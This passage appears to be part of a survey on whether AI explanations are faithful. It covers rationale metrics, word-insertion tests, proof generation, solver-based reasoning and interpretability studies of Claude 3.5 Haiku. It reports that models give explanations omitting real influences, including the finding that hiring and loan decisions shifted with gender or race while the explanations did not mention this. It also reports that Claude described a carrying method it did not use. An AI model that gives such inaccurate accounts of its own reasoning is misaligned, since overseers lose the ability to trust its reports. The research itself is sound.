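An obvious remedy for restatement is to compare each rationale with a sentence that only restates the answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, built a measure on this idea. They first turn the question and answer into a plain statement b, which they call a vacuous rationale. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". Then they train two classifiers to predict the answer y. The first, g′, reads only b, and the second, g, reads b and the rationale r. The score is

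REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60 (the numbers here are invented). If the rationale "Cold slows the growth of mould" raises it to 0.90, REV is ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.41. A rationale that repeats b leaves the probability at 0.60 and scores 0. If "Mushrooms grow in damp soil" lowers it to 0.30, the score is −0.69.

Human rationales scored 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, consistent with the raters' view of the two datasets. On CoS-E, rationales that T5 generated for the correct answers scored 0.41, higher than the human rationales it was trained on.

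Even the human rationales scored only 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute this to formulas such as "A implies B", but the measure may also be part of the cause. A probability can't exceed 1, so REV can't exceed −log g′(y | b). For e-SNLI, b is a statement that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, which amounts to stating the label. If g′ therefore gives the right label a probability of 0.93, no rationale can score above about 0.07.

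REV still measures the information a rationale adds better than the older measures do. These are the accuracy gain that Wiegreffe and colleagues used and leakage-adjusted simulatability, which calculates the gain separately for rationales that give away the answer and those that don't, then averages the two. If 80 leaking rationales raise accuracy by 2 points and 20 non-leaking ones raise it by 10, the plain average is 3.6 and the adjusted one is 6. On ECQA, both older measures gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones. Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how much information the rationales added for 230 questions. REV ranked the four sources of rationales in the same order as the raters, and the older measures did not.

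A rationale can score high even when the answer is wrong. Rationales from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two large models of the time, scored 0.92 and 0.99 on average, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. LaMDA could evidently write informative reasons for wrong answers.

A high score doesn't show that a rationale is faithful either, since neither classifier has access to the model that made the decision. The sentence about hamburgers and good times would get the same REV score whether the model had used that knowledge or just chosen the only option that fits the grammar.

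### Do the answer and the rationale depend on the same things?

A joint model might learn to answer and to write good rationales as two unrelated skills, so Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests that it should pass if the skills were connected.

The first test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answers changed while the rationales stayed good, or the other way round, the two could not be closely connected. On CoS-E v1.0, both stayed stable until the noise had a variance of 15, and both became much worse at 20. At that level, the rationale for the hamburger question became "a hamburger is a hamburger".

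The second test uses gradients to find the input words that matter most to the answer. The researchers masked the top 10, 20 or 30% of these words throughout the dataset, retrained the model and checked its rationales. This harmed the rationales more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most to the rationale likewise made the answers less accurate. T5 passed both tests on all three datasets.

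The tests are fairly easy to pass. Enough noise makes any input unreadable, so two unrelated skills could fail at about the same noise level. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also criticize the thresholds for calling the two results similar as too loose.

Wiegreffe and colleagues themselves describe association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and the model that relies on grammar shows why. Garbling "have fun" with noise or masking it would spoil both the model's answer and its rationale. The model could therefore pass both tests and still give the rationale that meals with friends are enjoyable, even though it chose the answer by grammar.

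### Inserting a word

The word-insertion test, which Yuan and colleagues used to evaluate G-TEx, is stricter. It comes from Atanasova and colleagues, who tried inserting different words or short phrases at several places in each input. When an insertion changed the answer, they counted the new rationale as unfaithful if it mentioned none of the inserted words.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral" because not all men are tall. When the hypothesis becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", it correctly answers "contradiction", but its rationale is "A man is not a tall person".

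Atanasova and colleagues tested T5-Base in four arrangements, with one or two models and with rationales that did or didn't depend on the answer. Some of the inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from a separate model trained to find words that change the answer. The table gives the range across the four arrangements.

| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Share of these with an unfaithful rationale | Unfaithful rationales among all examples |
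|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

None of the four arrangements was consistently the most faithful, so the choice between a pipeline and a joint model seems to matter less here than Wiegreffe and colleagues' results suggest. The last column depends on how hard the researchers search for influential words, so, as they point out, it does not estimate how many rationales are unfaithful in general.

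A second test works in the opposite direction and builds a new input from the rationale. One model labelled a pair "neutral" and wrote "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers then gave it the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", and it answered "entailment", which contradicts its rationale. The test found a problem in 8–10% of all e-SNLI examples and 23–40% of ComVE examples, though the researchers could build a new input for fewer than half of the e-SNLI examples. CoS-E rationales have no regular form from which to build an input, so the test can't be applied to the kind of question that started this section.

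Word insertion works on any dataset, but it also has weaknesses. An inserted word may change the answer without being a reason for it, for instance by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check. The test also searches the rationale for the exact inserted word, so a paraphrase would count as an omission. They found no paraphrases in 800 rationales they read, but larger models may reword more freely. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to make the insertions more natural but still relies on matching the exact word.

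### Rationales that mention everything

A model can pass the word-insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its rationale. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore ask whether a rationale mentions influential words more often than words with little influence. They also measure how much influence each insertion has. In the original test, an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't count.

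Their measure of influence is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the insertion (P) and after it (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. If the probabilities of three labels change from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.55 + 0.60) = 0.60. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. A model that repeats its whole input in the rationale gets no credit, because it mentions words that barely affect the prediction as often as words that change it a lot.

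The two tests give very different pictures of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, when it answers first and explains afterwards.

| Dataset | Answer-changing words that the rationale omits | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the original test and worst on the new one. The model had seen ECQA's long human rationales as examples and, like them, repeated much of the question. Its rationales mentioned most of the influential words because they repeated most of the question's words. This also casts doubt on the earlier experiment's comparisons between datasets, where rationales for e-SNLI may have mentioned the inserted words just because they follow the wording of its sentences.

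### Results for larger and newer models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the comparison to 75 open models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They kept only the most natural 5% of insertions and tried 20,000 of these on each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE.

They also found a flaw in the correlation. Strong models rarely change their answers, and on ComVE only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. Suppose that 14 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer, and that its rationales mention 12 of the 14 influential words and 197 of the 986 harmless ones. The correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is 0.19. If half of the insertions had changed the answer and both mention rates had stayed the same, it would be 0.66. So the correlation penalizes longer rationales heavily when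 influential words are rare.

Their alternative treats the rationale as a detector of influential words. They ask the model for rationales of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words the rationale mentions against the share of harmless words it mentions, then measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information about which words are influential, and 1 is a perfect score. The method doesn't need probabilities, so it also works for models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers don't always make them available.

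Within each family, larger models scored higher, and models that were more accurate on the tasks were also more faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no effect of size, but they compared far fewer models, with 100 examples per task. The later result is better evidence, though it comes from models from 2025 or earlier.

Two examples from Qwen 2.5 72B show what the scores reflect. In the first, the hypothesis says that a teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer from neutral to contradiction, and the rationale mentioned the word. In the second, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis says that he is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. Adding "greyish" before "building" changed the answer to "entailment", with a probability of 93.8%, and the rationale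 said that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

The rationale fails the test because it doesn't include "greyish". The colour of a building would be an odd reason to give, and the word may only have led the model to interpret the scene differently. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the rationale that such a trivial detail can reverse the answer.

Siegel and colleagues point out that when an accurate model answers a commonsense question, the true reason and the convincing one will usually be the same. They may differ when people would disapprove of the true reason. Siegel and colleagues describe another study, in which eight leading models made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Changes to gender, race, religion, Spanish fluency or the formality of the writing affected the decisions, but the models' explanations did not mention these influences. Good results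 on e-SNLI or ECQA are therefore weak evidence about rationales for such decisions.

### Faithful, or only consistent?

Parcalabescu and Frank object, as noted in the opening section, that insertion tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider this self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Eight existing tests, run on 11 open models, gave widely different results. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of the tests apply to rationales that follow the answer and others to chains of thought, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for both.

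Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how the input contributes to the answer and to the rationale. It calculates each input word's Shapley value for the answer and for each word of the rationale. Rescaling and averaging these values gives two lists of contributions, one for the answer and one for the rationale. The score is the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. If "friends", "hamburger" and "trying" contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to the answer but 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the rationale, the score is 0.64.

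The 11 models had CC-SHAP scores between −0.11 and 0.18 for rationales written after the answer on e-SNLI, so the input words contributed very differently to answers and rationales. Part of this difference is probably harmless, since a full sentence needs words that a one-word answer doesn't. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP gets a step closer to the model's internal workings, and they class it as another measure of self-consistency.

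Their objection limits what we can conclude from a passed test, but a failed test is still informative, whatever we call it. Someone who believed the rationale "A man is not a tall person" would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer about a tall person in a black suit.

Testing single adjectives, however, is a crude way to find out what a model relies on. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whole concepts instead. For each concept in a question, it compares how much changing the concept affects the answer with how often the model's explanations include the concept as an influence. The explanations are faithful to the extent that the two agree.

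For the hamburger question, the concepts might be the food and the companions. Suppose that changing "with friends" to "alone" lowers the probability of "have fun" by 0.60, while changing the hamburger to a salad lowers it by only 0.02 (both numbers invented). If the explanations cite the friends 90% of the time and the hamburger 85% of the time, they are right about the friends but greatly overstate the hamburger's influence. Changing the option "tasty" to "eat something tasty" could also expose the model that relies on grammar, because it would remove the grammatical cue that favors "have fun".

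Even this test only compares outputs with other outputs. According to Sun, methods from 2025 and 2026 go further by changing a model's hidden states and comparing the effects on its answer and its rationale. Researchers using these methods have to decide in advance which states or concepts are relevant, and Sun says it is unsettled whether any current measure captures faithfulness rather than consistency or something even narrower. For now, the most direct way to check the hamburger rationale is to change the friends, the food and the options one at a time and see which changes affect the answer.

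## Deduction from stated rules: proofs, trees and programs

Some questions come with all the facts and rules needed to answer them. A hospital's policy on free meals gives a small example:

1. Dana is a nurse.
2. Dana works nights.
3. Omar works nights.
4. Nurses are hospital staff.
5. Hospital staff who work nights get a free meal.

Does Dana get a free meal? She does, and a highlight would mark sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5. Without any one of these, the question would stay open. But the highlight doesn't show how the sentences combine, whereas a proof does:

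- From 1 and 4, Dana is hospital staff.
- From that conclusion, 2 and 5, Dana gets a free meal.

Another proof uses the same four sentences but starts with the two rules:

- From 4 and 5, nurses who work nights get a free meal.
- From that conclusion, 1 and 2, Dana gets a free meal.

A model could also use these sentences but misread sentence 5 as giving a free meal to all hospital staff and to everyone who works nights. It would be right about Dana, but it would also conclude that Omar gets a free meal, although nothing says he is hospital staff. The same highlight therefore fits two correct derivations and a mistaken one.

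No highlight can explain the answer about Omar, because it depends on a missing sentence. Which answer is right also depends on a convention. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that the facts and rules don't prove is false, so he gets no meal. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown".

### Proofs

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 to answer such questions and prove the answers. Facts and rules alternate in the model's proofs, with facts satisfying the conditions of a rule and the rule producing a new fact. The first proof about Dana fits this format, but the second doesn't because it combines two rules before using any fact.

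The model writes a proof as a single line that starts from the conclusion. For Dana, it would be:

`# rule5%conc1 & fact2 # rule4%conc2 fact1`

The sign "#" introduces a rule, "%" attaches the rule's conclusion, and "&" joins two conditions. So conclusion 1 follows from fact 2 and conclusion 2 by rule 5, and conclusion 2 follows from fact 1 by rule 4. The model then writes the two conclusions in English. If no proof exists, it writes "None".

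Tafjord and colleagues used five datasets of 100,000 questions each. Software generated the facts and rules from small logic programs and used templates to put them into English. The datasets differ in reasoning depth, from depth 0, where the answer is one of the given facts, to depth 5. Dana's question has depth 2. When the training data covered all these depths, the model answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every depth. A proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches a known proof, and some questions have more than 3,000 known proofs. The share of correct proofs fell from 99.6% at depth 0 to 86.4% at depth 5.

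The researchers compared two ways of producing a proof. An all-at-once model writes the answer and then the whole proof. An iterative model writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule, adds it to the facts and repeats this until nothing new follows. The system then looks for the question among the conclusions. The table shows results under the open-world assumption for models that saw questions only up to depth 3 in training.

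| Depth | All-at-once: correct answers | All-at-once: correct proofs | Iterative: correct answers | Iterative: correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 98.8% | 86.4% |

At depth 5, the all-at-once model gave a right answer with a wrong proof for more than half of the questions. Those proofs can't show how it found the answers. Its correct proofs may not show this either, because the model writes them after the answer.

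Tafjord and colleagues tried to address this by asking the model about each step of its proof as a separate question. At depth 5, only 16.4% of its proofs were correct and passed this check. Passing shows that the model's answers agree with the steps, but not that the model used them.

The iterative model's proofs consist of steps it actually took. On hand-written rules about birds and electric circuits, 97.0% of its proofs were correct, compared with 84.5% for the all-at-once model. But it wastes work, since it would derive everything it could about Dana and Omar before anyone looked up the question. How the network carries out each step remains unexplained.

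### Entailment trees

School science has few strict rules, so reasoning about it is looser. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of this kind of reasoning, with 1,840 trees that support the correct answers to multiple-choice science questions. The leaves of a tree are known facts. Each step combines some of them into a new conclusion, and the last step reaches a statement made from the question and its answer. For example, one step combines "reflective objects reflect light" with "a mirror is a reflective object" to conclude that a mirror reflects light.

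EntailmentBank's facts come mostly from an older dataset, WorldTree. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe WorldTree as connecting facts through the words they share, so its explanations resemble a highlight with links. EntailmentBank adds the order of the inferences. Its annotators needed about 20 minutes per question and wrote 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per tree. Each step had to reach a conclusion that "a person would typically infer", which software can't check as it would check a formal proof.

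Dalvi and colleagues therefore scored a model's trees by comparing them with the human ones, checking whether the leaves were the same, whether each step combined the same inputs and whether the intermediate conclusions had similar wording. A whole tree counted as correct only if it passed all three checks. The model was again T5 with 11 billion parameters.

| What the model receives besides the question and answer | All leaves correct | All steps correct | Whole tree correct |
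|---|---|---|---|
| Only the facts it needs | 89.4% | 38.2% | 35.3% |
| Those facts and some irrelevant ones | 48.8% | 27.7% | 25.6% |
| 25 facts from a search of the whole collection | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The first row almost directly tests what a highlight leaves out. The model received exactly the right facts, yet all its steps matched the human tree for only 38.2% of questions. With irrelevant facts added, it got 79.3% of one-step trees right, 17.9% of two-step trees and none of the 51 trees with six or more steps.

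These scores are too low, because the same leaves can form several valid trees. If a person derives a conclusion from three facts at once and the model first combines two of them, the model gets full marks for leaves but none for steps. Human judges accepted 58% of 50 trees from the easiest version of the task, while the automatic score for that version was about 35%.

Whatever its score, such a tree doesn't explain how a model chose an answer, because the model receives the correct answer and builds a tree that leads to it. The tree can still show how the answer follows from evidence, which is what Dalvi and colleagues set out to do.

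### Answering only from selected sentences

The opposite approach produces the answer from the explanation. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) does this by using one language model as two modules. The selection module receives the question and all the sentences and picks a few. The inference module receives only those few, without the question, and writes a conclusion from them. The system adds this conclusion to the other sentences and repeats both steps.

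For Dana, the selection module should first pick sentences 1 and 4, and the inference module should write that she is hospital staff. In the next round, the selection module can pick this new sentence along with 2 and 5. When the researchers let the selection module write freely, it often made up facts, so they had it score the available sentences and took the one with the highest probability.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% over ten reasoning tasks with this method, 41.32% when it wrote out a chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. Comparing against the 2.94% score exaggerates the benefit, because the model had to produce the exact wording of the answer. When it only had to choose among given options, where guessing is easier, it scored 57.31% without any written reasoning.

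Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained separate models for the two roles and added a third that decides when to stop and answers from the last conclusion. They also defined what a good reasoning trace is. A trace is a series of steps

(s₀, i₀), (s₁, i₁), …, (sₙ, iₙ)

where sₖ is the set of sentences selected in step k and iₖ is the conclusion. The trace is connected if every sentence in sₖ comes from the original text or is an earlier conclusion. It is valid if it is connected and each iₖ follows logically from sₖ.

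The design nearly guarantees connected traces, because the selection module can only choose existing sentences. The traces can still be invalid, since the inference module is a language model and can draw a wrong conclusion. When the system also searched among several possible traces, it answered 99.4% of ProofWriter questions correctly at depth 1 and 63.4% at depth 5.

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers depended on the traces by deleting the facts from the ProofWriter questions and leaving only the rules, which made a correct proof impossible. The accuracy of their system, run without the search, fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it reported that it couldn't answer. The accuracy of a model trained to write a proof and then an answer fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%. The researchers suspect that this model looked for a rule whose conclusion matched the question. In the hospital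 example, such a model might answer "yes" because sentence 5 ends with "get a free meal". Its accuracy had little room to fall, though, because guessing would give 50%.

The selection module still receives the question, so it could compute an answer before selecting sentences, like the generator in Lei and colleagues' system for beer reviews. The trace wouldn't show why the module selected those sentences.

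### Valid but not faithful, faithful but not valid

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true or whether anyone used the argument to reach the conclusion. The table gives an example of each combination of validity and faithfulness.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The iterative model's proof that Dana gets a free meal | A correct proof from a model that only matched the question with the end of sentence 5 |
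| Not valid | "Brian is a lion and Brian is white, so lions are white. Greg is a lion, so Greg is white." | A proof with a wrong step, written after a lucky guess |

The argument about lions is close to one that Creswell and colleagues' system produced when they asked it for Greg's colour. The argument is invalid, because one lion being white doesn't prove that another is. But a reader can see from the trace that the system based its answer on Brian's colour, and that the answer would probably change if Brian were green. A valid proof written after the system had answered might not support that kind of prediction.

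A proof checker tests whether the steps are valid, not whether the model used them to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes two extremes that can both produce a correct chain of steps: perfect step-by-step reasoning, where the answer depends only on the written step, and perfect skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the original problem. This suggests testing a model by replacing "Dana is hospital staff" with "Dana is a visitor" in its proof and letting it continue. If it still concludes that Dana gets a meal, it probably isn't using that step.

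### Programs run by a solver

A language model can also leave the deduction to other software. In the system of Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model translates a question into symbolic form, and a deterministic solver computes the answer. Dana's question might become this program:

```
nurse(Dana)
works_nights(Dana)
works_nights(Omar)
nurse(x) → staff(x)
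staff(x) and works_nights(x) → free_meal(x)
query: free_meal(Dana)
```

The solver can apply the rules to the facts until it derives the query, or work backwards from the query to the facts. Either way, it uses only the program. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the symbolic chain is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system, adds the condition that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

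That condition mixes two questions, whether the program produced the answer and whether it correctly translates the question. Suppose the model leaves out "works_nights(x)" when it translates the last rule. The solver still answers "yes" for Dana, and the faulty program accurately shows how it reached that answer. But the program no longer matches the hospital's policy, because it would also give a free meal to a nurse on the day shift. The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer, and nothing in the program explains why the model left out "works_nights(x)".

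Running the program won't expose this mistake. *SymbolLKG* (2026) sends the solver's error messages back to the language model, which rewrites the code until it works without errors or the time limit is reached. The paper calls the result "a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment". That may be true of the code, but this method would not correct the faulty meal program, which runs at the first attempt and produces no error message.

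For short problems, people can check the translation themselves. In an example from *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), each line of the program appears with its English sentence. "Every dumpus is not red" is next to a rule that makes "red" false for any dumpus. Someone who can read the notation would easily spot a missing condition.

### How often the translation fails

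Mathematical arguments are much harder to compare line by line. Most recent work on them uses Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the meaning of the original sentence.

For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts examined 100 statements that models had translated. Common errors included missing or wrong conditions and references to the wrong mathematical object. For instance, a translation of an inequality problem might omit the question of when the two sides are equal, which is the same kind of mistake as the missing night shift.

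Studies measure the error rate at different points, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *Safe* (2025) translated individual steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, and 30,809 of 43,652 (71%) were syntactically valid. The researchers separately used a language model to judge whether the translations kept their meaning. *ProofFlow* (2025) translated whole written proofs. Its best version translated 53.3% of the steps without an error, compared with 42.8% for a version that ignored which steps depend on which others. Most of the failures were in meaning, not syntax.

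*LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that checks people's written proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct. The system reported errors in 11 of these and called another 4 incomplete, so it gave the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of the correct proofs. The study separately assesses whether a verdict is accurate and whether the translation preserves what the person wrote. This distinction is useful because a system can reject a bad proof for an error that its own translation introduced.

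Mistranslations also affect the tests. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a standard benchmark that nobody could prove as written, and others that were easier than the original problems. In *Mathesis* (2025), the same proving model solved 26.6% of a set of problems with one translator and 49.6% with another. The researchers in that study excluded proofs that ended with the Lean command "apply?", because they passed verification but contained no real reasoning.

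For anyone who relies on a checked explanation, the most relevant number is how many wrong translations get through. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) calls this the accepted-error rate:

accepted-error rate = wrong translations accepted / all translations accepted

The translation checker in *Mathesis* has a precision of 94%, so 6% of the translations it accepts are wrong. An explanation may need many translations. If errors were independent, ten accepted translations would all be right only 54% of the time.

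Researchers have also begun to formalise ordinary explanations. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) translates inferences about people's intentions into the language of Isabelle/HOL, another proof system. If the prover fails at a step, the language model receives that step as feedback. Repeated runs on the same input sometimes gave different verdicts, so a single failure is weak evidence against an explanation. The researchers therefore took a majority vote. Repeated correction makes an explanation more likely to be valid, but the corrected version may have less to do with how the model originally reached its answer.

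### Questions that don't fit the format

Deduction needs complete premises, which real questions rarely include. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that their system assumes a text with all the necessary facts. A model can sometimes identify a missing fact. Tafjord and colleagues trained one to list each fact that would, by itself, make an unproven conclusion provable. For Omar's meal, these would be "Omar is hospital staff" and "Omar is a nurse". The list was exactly right for about 94% of the template-based questions, but for only 62% of the questions on one hand-written set of rules about electricity.

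For the hamburger question in the previous section, the missing premise would be that meals with friends are enjoyable, which is usually but not always true. With "usually" in the premise, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, and with "always", the proof is valid but has a false premise. Inductive arguments like the one about Greg have a similar problem, since the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it.

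*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the rules of logic when a translation may contain errors or a question has no unique formal answer. More questions then fit the format, but the solver can no longer guarantee that the answer follows from the premises as written.

Other decisions depend on whether a word applies. A film-review classifier could use the rule that a review is negative if its criticism outweighs its praise. The rule is easy to write as a program, but nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as criticism and how much weight to give it. Similarly, if the hospital gave free meals to staff who work "unreasonable hours", people would dispute only whether Dana's hours were unreasonable. Once someone had decided that, a solver could apply the policy without error.

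## Two-step questions and sums: steps that are never written down

The proof about Dana includes a written middle step, "Dana is hospital staff". Language models often answer questions that need a middle step without writing that step down. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

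A highlight would mark "Dallas" and "capital", and probably "state". These are the right words, but no highlight can show "Texas", because it is in neither the question nor the answer. A free-text rationale can include it: "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." But a model could produce the same rationale without having used Texas to reach its answer, if "Dallas" and "Austin" appeared together so often in its training data that it links them directly.

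Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and engineers updated only that fact in both models. The model that goes through Texas should now answer "Houston", while the model with the direct association would still answer "Austin". Before the update, the same highlight and rationale fit both models, so researchers have to examine internal states to tell them apart.

### Reading a hidden state and replacing it

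While a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates the list. These lists are the model's hidden states. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer ℓ:

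readout = softmax(W × norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the state, norm rescales it, W is the conversion matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Texas" ranks near the top in the middle layers and "Austin" only in the later ones, the model may have taken two steps.

A readable "Texas" isn't proof, because the model might retrieve it on seeing "Dallas" and then never use it. Patching tests for use:

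1. Run the model on the Dallas question and record the answer.
2. Run it on the same question about Oakland and save the state from which "California" is readable.
3. Run the Dallas question again, overwrite the corresponding state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the later layers depend on that state. But the saved state may also contain "Oakland", so a direct association between Oakland and Sacramento could produce the same change. To rule this out, researchers have to replace only the part of the state that represents California.

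In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the two steps in the attention heads of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They intervened on individual heads in 100 cases and measured the effect on the intermediate entity and on the answer. Heads that mainly affected the intermediate entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer. Many heads affected both, so the steps overlap.

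### The Dallas question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. The nodes in these graphs are parts of the model's internal state, whereas other graphs link the sentences of written reasoning. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes how to build one:

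1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a larger set of units, called features, to reproduce the neurons' combined output with only a few features active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Copy its attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output.
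3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the weak connections, label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

The contribution in the third step is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = aₛ × w

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s, and w is the total weight of the direct connections from s to t on this prompt. For example, suppose the "Texas" features contribute 2.0 to "say Austin" and the "say a capital" features contribute 1.2 (invented numbers). If "say Austin" becomes active only when its total input exceeds 3, it needs both contributions, so the threshold creates an interaction even though the contributions add up.

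In the graph for the Dallas question, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two branches meet at "say Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model and not Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues then tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Change to the model's internal state | Result |
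|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last row is the best evidence for a step through Texas. The researchers took the California features from the Oakland question but left the word "Dallas" in place, so an association with Oakland is an unlikely explanation. Similar replacements with places that aren't US states also worked, but some had to be applied more strongly.

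To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. As with deleting words, this may put the model in a state it rarely or never reaches by itself.

The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore used both the two-step route and this direct shortcut, and a faithful explanation should include both. The California experiment shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributed in the run without the intervention.

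### 36 + 59

People usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gets 95 using pathways that work in parallel.

| Pathway | Intermediate step | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

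Together these give 95. A highlight would mark "36", "59" and the plus sign, which would be equally right for the school method.

The intermediate features are necessary because of how features work. The input to a feature is a sum, so a feature that reads two numbers receives u(first) + v(second) + c. Suppose one had to be active exactly when the numbers add up to 5. For 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would receive

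u(1) + v(4) + c and u(2) + v(3) + c

and both must be above its threshold. For 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, it would receive

u(1) + v(3) + c and u(2) + v(4) + c

These two inputs have the same total as the first two, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The feature would then be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model needs a layer of narrower features in between, like entries in an addition table.

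The researchers also tested the pathways by suppressing individual groups of features. Suppressing those for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the approximate size mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence supports the separation between the pathways better than it supports any account of how a disrupted pathway produces a particular digit.

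When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They also traced the answer for this longer prompt and found the same features as before. The model described a valid way to add the numbers and was right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but it included a carrying step that the researchers didn't find and left out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

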